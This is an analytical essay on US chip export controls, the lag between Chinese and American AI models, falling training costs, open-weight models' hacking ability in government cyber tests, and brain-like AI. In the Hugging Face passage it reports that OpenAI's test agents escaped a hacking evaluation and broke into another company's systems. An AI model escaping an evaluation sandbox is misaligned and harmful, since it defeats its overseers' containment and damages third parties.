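Rhodium Group traces the change to a political scandal. After the midterm elections, reports emerged that the Commerce Department had paused an investigation of Megaspeed when Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials. Jensen Huang resigned at the request of Nvidia's board, though Nanos and colleagues report that he was back in charge by early December. Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist on November 23. BIS (2026), the bureau that issues the controls, credited the Treasury Department and the National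 Security Council with writing the new rule when it announced it.

The rule requires a license when a seller knows that a data center will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster explains "significant" as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips, and operators that already serve them above the limit have 90 days to get a license. Separately, most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license for advanced chips regardless of who their customers are, with an exception for American-owned companies.

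A limit of 760 H100s is low for a company with millions of users, but it still allows some substantial training. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, four fifths of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. A laboratory could also rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators and send the model's weights between them itself, which is practical for reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether officials would treat the operators' sites as linked.

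The first effects went beyond what the rule requires. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. They also point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from China.

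### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on its capabilities index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that set a new high on the index in that period was American. On this measure, Chinese models did not catch up during 2025, although RAND had expected them to. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, below the 146.8 that OpenAI's o3 had reached in April and the 154.0 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

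According to Epoch AI, the best models with public weights have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026, which is a shorter lag than in the first comparison. Most of the best open models are Chinese, but this doesn't prove that China has caught up by three months, because the two averages cover different periods and Alibaba, for one, also keeps some of its models closed.

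Any single measurement of the lag is also very noisy. Z.AI released GLM-5.1 on April 7, 2026, and it scored 149.9. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, so the lag was eight months. Thirteen days later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. That was higher than GPT-5's score, so the next American model for comparison was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, and the lag was five months. A difference of less than two points shortened the lag by three months, although the uncertainty range for each score is about ten points wide.

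In mid-2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the capability gap look even smaller. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Analysts cited in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) suggested that it could reduce the American lead to weeks. A month later, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China level with the United States and its allies in AI models, but far behind in chips and cloud computing.

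Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much larger difference when they tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

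### Why months and percentages disagree

A score less than half as high can reflect a lag of only months. That same July, the British institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) helps to explain how such a short lag could produce such a large difference in scores. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps that the institute had ever seen on long cyber tasks, so a model a few months behind could score much lower. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October and matched Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new and harder tests. The lag was still about four months, but the difference in scores at that level had disappeared.

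Percentages can also make a gap look too small. Stanford researchers put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent, but on many scales a percentage depends on an arbitrary starting point. GPT-5.5 scores 158.2 on Epoch AI's index, about 5 percent more than GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. Only differences between scores are meaningful on this index, so subtracting 100 from every score would lose no information, but GPT-5.5's lead would become 16 percent.

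A gap measured in months is easier to interpret because it shows how much warning a government gets before others have a capability, but it doesn't show how much the leader can do with its advantage in the meantime. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American model within 93 days on one index but was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on another. Critics of the controls could cite the first result, and supporters the second.

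### How long a lag should a sixfold gap produce?

The lag formula, which assumes that both sides have the same algorithms and add compute equally fast, gives a rough estimate. If chip stocks grow by a factor of 2.5 a year and efficiency improves sixfold a year, a sixfold gap in compute produces a lag of about eight months. The lag would be about 11 months if efficiency improved threefold a year, and about six months if it improved sixteenfold.

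Epoch AI's seven-month average falls within that range. The short lag is therefore poor evidence that compute doesn't matter, because a theory in which compute matters a great deal predicts about the same lag. The match doesn't prove that theory either, since China's compute and algorithms have both changed in ways the formula leaves out.

Rhodium Group projects the gap to 2030 on two paths. On the transactional path, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. On the strict path, it stops smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraws the licenses for H200s. The last column shows the formula's results for Rhodium's ratios, with sixfold efficiency gains.

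| Path and year | Compute gap | Lag from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional, 2027 | 7 to 1 | 9 months |
| Transactional, 2030, slow growth in Chinese chipmaking | 5 to 1 | 7 months |
| Transactional, 2030, fast growth | 3 to 1 | 5 months |
| Strict, 2027 | 12 to 1 | 11 months |
| Strict, 2030, slow growth | 17 to 1 | 13 months |
| Strict, 2030, fast growth | 5 to 1 | 7 months |

The compute gap between countries may differ from the gap between their leading laboratories. AI Futures Project expects a fivefold American lead in compute to keep China only three to six months behind, partly because many companies share each country's chips. If the leading American laboratory has 15 percent of its country's compute and the leading Chinese one has 25 percent, a sixfold national gap leaves the American laboratory with only 3.6 times as much compute, which implies a lag of under six months.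 The Institute for Progress's ten-to-one estimate for the top laboratories implies a longer lag of ten months.

If smugglers supplied a third of China's compute, they raised its stock by half, which by the same formula shortens the lag by less than two months. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement against every kind of leak would double the compute gap, which would lengthen the lag by about three months. That is a useful amount of time, but no more than the difference between GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, two models released in the same month.

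### What to expect in 2027

If compute matters less than officials assumed, the best Chinese models should stay four to seven months behind throughout 2027 even if the compute gap doubles, and laboratories with few chips should do about as well as those with many. This would be the most damaging result for the controls, but establishing it would take a year or more of model releases because the expected effect of a doubled gap is so small.

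Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and argues that Chinese laboratories are close only because of their talent, their use of loopholes and their distillation of American models. If loopholes are the main reason, the lag should grow once the November rule takes full effect, and it should grow most for companies such as Moonshot that train on rented chips. Some observers already expect the lag to grow. The headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months. The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) likewise forecasts that the American lead will grow from between three and six months to nine months. These forecasts are close to what the formula gives for a doubled gap.

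If distillation filled the gap, better protection of American models' outputs should slow even the Chinese companies that have enough chips. Those companies should fall behind most in skills that are easy to copy, such as coding.

The effect of the controls may also be delayed. A model released in 2026 depends on chips that its developer bought a year or two earlier and on research that began before that. American companies have only recently started training on very large numbers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On this view, the lag should grow in 2027 even if Chinese companies find ways around the new rule, and most where a larger pretraining run helps.

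This last explanation has lost some credibility. In early 2025, officials and Amodei expected the effect of the controls to become clear as Blackwell chips spread, but according to the British institute's figures, the lag on cyber tasks shrank between 2025 and July 2026. Supporters can reply that China got Blackwells too, which Epoch AI estimates made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on leaks in the controls rather than a delay in their effect, and there should be fewer leaks after November 2026.

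Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two paths it describes, because fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries within the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. In that case the compute gap might grow only a little, and the lag in 2027 would be weak evidence for any of these explanations.

### Has scarcity made Chinese laboratories more efficient?

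If a shortage of chips drives innovation, Chinese labs should get more from the same training compute than American ones. OpenAI made a rough test possible in August 2025 by publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose training compute outsiders can estimate with some confidence. The table uses scores and estimates from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Training operations | Capabilities index |
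|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 138.5 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 did clearly better than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with the same compute, and DeepSeek's model did about as well as OpenAI's with a quarter less. This somewhat supports the idea that Chinese laboratories are more efficient, but a shortage of chips doesn't explain the pattern very well, because Alibaba has more chips than almost any other Chinese company. OpenAI also built gpt-oss-120b to be cheap to run, and may not have put its best methods into a model it was giving away. Alibaba trained Qwen3 heavily on the kinds of questions that benchmarks contain.

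OpenAI's models show that a laboratory can become much more efficient without a shortage of compute. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 125.8. gpt-oss-120b took less than a quarter of that compute and scores almost 14 points higher.

Chinese progress during 2025 was still impressive. DeepSeek's R1, trained with about 4.0 × 10^24 operations, scored 139.3 in January. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, trained with about 4.2 × 10^24, scored 145.1 in November. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 narrowly passed xAI's Grok 4, which was six months older, with little more than a hundredth of its estimated training compute. Grok 4 is an easy model to beat on efficiency, because xAI seems to have gained little from much of the compute it used. The estimate of Grok 4's training compute is also speculative.

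The same figures suggest that Chinese laboratories were short of compute. Most of their leading models in 2025 took between 3 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, about as many as V3 took in 2024, while GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25. A laboratory that can't make its training runs larger has to improve its methods, and the Chinese laboratories did. But, as Allen argues, they might have done better still with more chips.

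DeepSeek and Moonshot have both described the shortage as a handicap, and Chinese buyers pay a premium for smuggled chips, which Epoch AI notes can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Companies might complain about a shortage that helped them in the long run, but they probably wouldn't pay that much to escape one that did them little harm.

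## Can the controls keep dangerous capabilities out of reach as costs fall?

A lead of several months is useful to a government that wants to stay ahead of China, since that only requires better models than China's, and falling costs help both countries. The lead is much less useful for stopping anyone from getting serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That requires keeping everyone below a fixed level of capability, and every fall in cost lets more people reach that level.

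The two aims also concern different people. China's government can easily pay for a $100 million training run. A small criminal or terrorist group can't, but chip controls do little to stop it because they only restrict exports to particular countries. A gang in Europe can rent chips like any other customer. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat competition with rival states separately from nonproliferation, their term for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. For nonproliferation, they propose tracking chips, protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft, and building safeguards against misuse into AI services.

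### How fast does a fixed capability get cheaper?

The cost of training a model to a fixed level falls for two reasons. A dollar buys more operations each year, and the training takes fewer of them. If the first improves by a factor of h each year and the second by a factor of r, then

cost after t years = cost today / (h × r)^t.

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the price of Nvidia's data-center chips doubles every 5.03 years, which is growth of 1.15 times a year. The chips' speed grows 1.62 times a year, so h, the yearly growth in speed per dollar, is about 1.4. Epoch AI estimates that r is about six, and the table also uses three as a slow assumption and 16 as a fast one. The table starts with a model that costs $100 million to train at the end of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys about 7 × 10^25 operations on H100s.

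| End of year | Slow (r = 3) | Middle (r = 6) | Fast (r = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2027 | $24 million | $12 million | $4.4 million |
| 2028 | $5.5 million | $1.4 million | $200,000 |
| 2029 | $1.3 million | $160,000 | $8,600 |
| 2030 | $310,000 | $19,000 | $380 |
| 2031 | $73,000 | $2,300 | $17 |

A small group with $100,000 could afford the training run in 2031 on the slow assumption, in 2030 on the middle one and in 2029 on the fast one. The last figures in the fast column are not believable, because researchers measured that rate over only about two years, but even the slow assumption leaves only five years.

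Making chips more expensive doesn't delay this by much. Under the middle assumption, a tenfold increase in the price of compute would postpone the date by 13 months. The 60 percent increase in China that AI Futures Project attributes to the controls would postpone it by less than three months.

The formula leaves out engineers, data and failed experiments, which a small group would find harder to get than chips. It also assumes the group has to train the model itself. If someone else publishes the weights of a good enough model, the group can download them for free and needs only the hardware to run it.

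### How soon does it run on a gaming card?

Epoch AI measured how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, to match the best models. It priced the card at under $2,500. The lag was about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, six months on a combined index, and 12 months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in December 2024. In July 2025, EXAONE 4.0, a Korean model with 32 billion weights, scored 74 percent. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size takes up 16 gigabytes, half of the card's memory.

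Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer. The data end in August 2025, and none of the four tests measures hacking or laboratory skills.

The strongest open models are far too big for one card. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, and just holding them would require more than 40 gaming cards or 18 H100s. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers would be enough, and would rent for about $79 an hour at September's price. No export rule aimed at clusters of thousands of chips will prevent someone from renting three servers. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a much stricter system, in which AI chips worldwide would carry a second processor that proves how their owners use them. Even then,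 they expect malicious users could probably still get small amounts of compute.

### What does it cost to use?

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Britain's AISI published more recent prices for hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The paper matches each open model with an older closed model of similar skill and compares the two on tasks that both always solved.

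| Closed model | Cost per task | Open model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $15.17 | GLM-5.2, four months later | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, five months later | $0.28 |

The cost fell by a factor of 2.5 in one pair and 45 in the other. These are advertised prices, which show what an attacker would pay but are a poor measure of technical progress because they include any profit the company takes. DeepSeek's model was also less capable than its price per task suggests. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking.

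Even a longer attack is cheap. When AISI later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated company networks, each successful run cost about $42, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

### Is a delay enough?

Supporters of the controls can reply that they don't have to keep a dangerous capability out of reach permanently. Whoever has the most compute usually reaches such a capability first and can build defenses before others get there. In hacking, for example, defenders could use the new model to find and fix flaws in important software. When attackers got an equally good model months later, they would find fewer flaws to exploit and do less damage. A lead over rivals would therefore also serve the second aim, at least for a while.

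This works only if the leader looks for dangerous capabilities, which can appear sooner than even specialists expect. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and two models released that April beat both trends by a wide margin.

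Defenders also have to be able to use the time. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, although many hospitals and factories will be slow to install it. Developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine against a new pathogen takes much longer. A lead of six months could therefore be valuable against hackers but nearly worthless against a biological weapon. Barriers that don't depend on chips, such as screening DNA orders for known pathogens, probably matter more for biology.

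Finally, the delay lasts only if nobody steals or publishes the model weights. A thief who copied the leader's model would end the delay at once. If a follower publishes an equally good model, the delay ends for everyone, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies.

### Claude Mythos and the open models of 2026

Events in 2026 came close to testing this argument. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to a limited group of industry partners. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up over previous ones. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI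 tests* reported that by mid-May a newer version had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and had also solved a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | selected partners |
| June | GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | anyone, with public weights |
| July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | anyone, with weights due by July 27 |
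| August 14 | GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | weights held back for safety work |
| August 25 | GLM-5.3 | anyone, with public weights |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Moonshot's customers |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | anyone, with public weights |

The open models released that summer were not yet as good. CAISI, the American testing center, rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability about level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI found the same on short tasks, but on long attacks GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. In July the two institutes tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit software flaws to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 did so in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

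GLM-5.3 was a much bigger step. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company wrote in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that this ability had "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so Z.AI more than doubled its scores on exploitation tests without a new pretraining run. A limit on the size of pretraining runs would not have prevented this improvement.

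GLM-5.3 was still well behind Anthropic's best model. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on one exploitation test, while Claude Mythos 5, released in June, scored 78.0 percent. On another test, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks and Mythos 5 solved 247. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that Z.AI adjusted the time limit on the second test for each model's speed, so the comparison doesn't show which model would finish first in a real attack. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models.

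Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 on AISI's newer simulated networks, which have stronger security, and it refused none of the tasks. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, a capability that Anthropic had restricted in April was available for anyone to download in November, which gave defenders about seven months to prepare.

The United States still extended its lead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest network, which had no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. But in the same few weeks, a capability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release became public. The controls were succeeding if the goal was to preserve the American lead, but had just failed if it was to deny others dangerous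 capabilities.

### Did defenders use the seven months?

Anthropic looked for the danger and gave some defenders a head start, but restricting a model also keeps it from most of the people who have to defend themselves. Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI presented GLM-5.3 as an alternative to Mythos for small security teams and open-source developers. Z.AI added safeguards that screen requests and block malicious ones, though critics said these are hard to enforce once anyone can download and alter the model.

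Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, had a practical reason to agree with Z.AI about access, because it used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's test agents escaped from a hacking evaluation and broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* finds this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The break-in also shows that a dangerous capability can cause harm while only the leader has it.

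So far there is little sign of a wave of attacks. Epoch AI's polls in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is mildly reassuring, but both polls came before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were public, and most people wouldn't know about an attack on their employer or their power company. At least the older of AISI's networks were easier targets than a well-defended company, because they had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

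The chip controls account for only part of the seven months. Assuming sixfold efficiency gains, the lag formula gives a delay of about two months from the 60 percent price increase, or about five months if the controls have instead tripled the compute gap. In either case, the controls helped indirectly, by slowing the Chinese laboratories that publish most of the best open models. This delays criminal groups in any country, even where they can buy all the chips they want.

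The delay for such groups ended in November because Moonshot published its model's weights. If the company had kept them private, as Alibaba does with some models, China would still have had the capability, but a small group would have needed to steal the model or train its own. Washington has no direct control over that decision, and its voluntary reviews of models for cyber risk reportedly don't cover open models. Z.AI's two-week delay suggests that Chinese companies may accept some limits on what they publish, but two weeks is very little time to fix vulnerable software around the world.

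## What would a real break from compute-heavy AI do to the strategy?

An AI model can become vastly cheaper to train without weakening the case for chip controls. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and by early 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy could train an equally good model for $73. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, cites these figures in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He roughly attributes the 600-fold fall to a factor of 8 from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from tuning the software to the chips. None of that required a new kind of AI, and companies bought far more chips over the same seven years.

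A real break is a change large enough to make false at least one of the four claims behind the controls: that capability depends on compute, that compute depends on advanced chips, that the United States can deny China those chips, and that the resulting lead lasts long enough to matter.

| Kind of break | Link that fails | Who gains most | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large one-time efficiency gain, open to all | lead lasts long enough, for capabilities that already exist | developers with few chips | chip and equipment limits, but only to preserve a relative lead |
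| Large efficiency gain that one laboratory keeps secret | lead lasts long enough, if the laboratory is Chinese | that laboratory | chip and equipment limits, as a brake on how far it can use the gain |
| More compute stops helping | capability depends on compute | followers | chip and equipment limits, but only on how many copies China can run |
| Move to different hardware | compute depends on advanced chips | whoever can make the new hardware | equipment limits, if factories need restricted machines |
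| Learning limited by experience or data | capability depends on compute | whoever has the data or the real-world access | neither |

None of these breaks the third link directly, because a new kind of AI doesn't make chips easier to smuggle.

### How each kind of break would work

If someone published a method that cut the compute needed for every capability a hundredfold, a run of 10^26 operations that took 29,000 H100s for 100 days would need only 290 H100s for the same time. That is well below the roughly 760 H100s that a foreign data center can devote to Chinese companies without a license, so the November 2026 rule would no longer keep anyone from today's best capabilities. But American laboratories would use the method too, and one with ten times the chips would still have ten times the effective compute. Once it had finished a new training run, its lead would return to about ten months,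 because a one-time gain doesn't change how fast either side improves afterward.

If one laboratory keeps the method secret, the outcome depends on which laboratory has it. An American laboratory with ten times its rival's chips would have a thousandfold lead in effective compute, worth about two and a half years by the lag formula. A Chinese laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips would have a tenfold lead, worth ten months. With equal chips its lead would be 20 months, so chip controls would halve the lead without preventing it. These estimates assume that the secret lasts, and spies and recruiters would have strong reasons to go after it, so guarding laboratories would help either government more than counting chips.

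Reinforcement learning provides some evidence that compute can stop helping. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the share of problems that a model solves as an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the compute spent, C_mid is the amount that produces half of the eventual gain, and B sets the steepness. Suppose the start is 20 percent, the ceiling is 60 percent and B is 1. A laboratory that spends C_mid reaches 40 percent, and one that spends ten times as much reaches 56. If each then increases its spending tenfold, they reach 56 and almost 60 percent, and the leader's extra chips are useful mainly for running more copies. But this ceiling applies to one training method and one set of problems. The controls would be seriously weakened only if laboratories hit a ceiling that no better method or harder problem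 could raise.

If AI moved to different hardware, export limits based on total processing performance might not cover it. Controls on chipmaking equipment would still restrict new digital chips but might not restrict analog or optical chips that old factories can make. The United States would lose more than China, because much of its lead consists of GPUs that its companies already own. Both countries would have to build up a stock of the new hardware from almost nothing.

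Some learning can't go much faster however many chips a laboratory has. A model that learns by running chemistry experiments has to wait for the reactions. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proposes measuring "informative compute", which counts only the compute spent on interactions that are useful for learning. If the useful share stays constant,

informative compute = useful share × total compute.

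A leader with ten times a follower's compute would have only twice as much informative compute if 5 percent of the leader's compute were informative, compared with 25 percent of the follower's. If this hypothesis is right, China's factories and its large population of AI users could matter more than its chips. Good simulations would make chips important again, because they turn compute into experience.

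### Byrnes's case for brain-like AI

Byrnes expects an extreme version of the efficiency gain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a learning algorithm like the one in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. His main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the brain itself. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, and the design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome. With that one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for.

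Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of this kind could train and run on something like one gaming card, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. OpenAI trained the original GPT-4 that year, and one server with eight H100s could do a thousandth of that computation in 11 weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train superintelligence, and Byrnes thinks knowing where all the giant data centers are would be "only marginally helpful" to governments. He also expects that getting from a system that seems irrelevant to superintelligence would take only zero to 30 person-years of research, which would leave almost no time to write new rules.

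A supporter of chip controls could reply that whoever had the most chips would still have the smartest or most numerous AIs. Byrnes had already answered this in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), arguing that an AI's ability to cause a pandemic depends on its absolute capability, and that the owners of bigger systems might never use them to protect everyone else. This is a good answer for a government worried about terrorists, but one worried about its power relative to China would still want more chips than China has.

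The weak point in Byrnes's case is that nobody knows the algorithm, despite decades of neuroscience. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive through sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made years earlier, but he lists a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also expects language models to be no more than a helpful tool in finding the next kind of AI. This expectation is harder to accept now that METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. If language models can find the new algorithm largely by themselves, the companies with the most chips may well find it first.

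### How much computing does a brain do?

Byrnes starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith estimated that signals cross the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, 10^13 to 10^15 times a second, and that a computer would need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying the two gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Byrnes considers 10^14 more than enough, and Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card runs at close to that speed. He also estimates that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in that card's memory.

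A 20-year-old has been learning for about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. The table shows each estimate multiplied by that time, on the assumption that H100s run at 40 percent of their peak speed.

| Estimate | Operations per second | H100s to run at human speed | Operations in 20 years | H100s to do 20 years' worth in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10^13 | 0.03 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 2 |
| Byrnes | 10^14 | 0.25 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 18 |
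| Carlsmith, high | 10^17 | 250 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 18,000 |

If the low estimate is right, no chip control could keep human-level AI from a determined hobbyist. If the high estimate is right, training would take about as many operations as GPT-5's did, and the controls would matter about as much as they do now. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were even further from Byrnes. Their median estimate for running human-level AI five years after its first demonstration was 3 × 10^17 operations a second, 3,000 times his figure.

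Counting operations may also make GPUs look better suited to the work than they are. A reply to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that the brain's operations are very sparse, while GPUs are built quite differently from nerve tissue. If so, brain-like AI might need new hardware as well as a new algorithm. The lifetime figures also leave out evolution, which shaped the brain's starting point over hundreds of millions of years. Byrnes thinks a small team could reproduce the important parts of that starting point by trial and error. If he is wrong, the search could take far more compute than the final training run.

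### Hooker's case that returns are fading

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead the research arm of the AI company Cohere, expects a more gradual change. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain. Dubach (2026) gives two of her examples in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 outperforms Falcon, which has 180 billion weights. Cohere's Aya 23 has 4.5 percent as many weights as BLOOM and outperforms it. Hooker also found a trend toward strong small models in two years of entries to a public leaderboard. She also argues that scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and compute, reliably predict only its pretraining error and not how well it will do useful tasks.

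The examples are weaker evidence about compute than they seem, because training compute depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of weights. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, Llama took 7.2 × 10^23 operations and Falcon 3.8 × 10^24. Llama is 22 times smaller but used about a fifth of the compute. Llama was also newer, and showing that returns are fading would require comparing models of different sizes trained with the same methods. OpenAI's rapid gains in pretraining since early 2026 suggest that larger runs still help a good deal when a laboratory does them well.

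Hooker's point about useful tasks holds up better, and it also applies to the law. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) questions whether a model's risk changes at any particular amount of compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below the diffusion rule's threshold, whether or not returns to scale are fading.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observed that researchers working on chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods able to use more computing power had eventually beaten them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) applies this lesson to policy, arguing that even if growth in scale slows, the most capable models will probably still be those that make effective use of a lot of compute.

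Several of the most important AI methods began on very little hardware. In 2012, researchers in Toronto used two gaming graphics cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current AI boom. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used less than a millionth of the operations later used to train GPT-5, which builds on that design. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds that the compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010.

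The best new methods also reward scale more than the ones they replace. In a simple scaling law, prediction error falls with compute C as

error = (C₀ / C)^α.

A breakthrough that raised the scaling exponent, α, would make the American lead in chips more valuable, because the same increase in compute would reduce error by more. If α is 0.05, cutting the error by 10 percent takes 8.2 times as much compute. If a new method raises α to 0.1, the same cut takes only 2.9 times as much. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives transformers as an example of a design with a better exponent, and cites work predicting that the advantage of mixture of experts will grow with training budgets.

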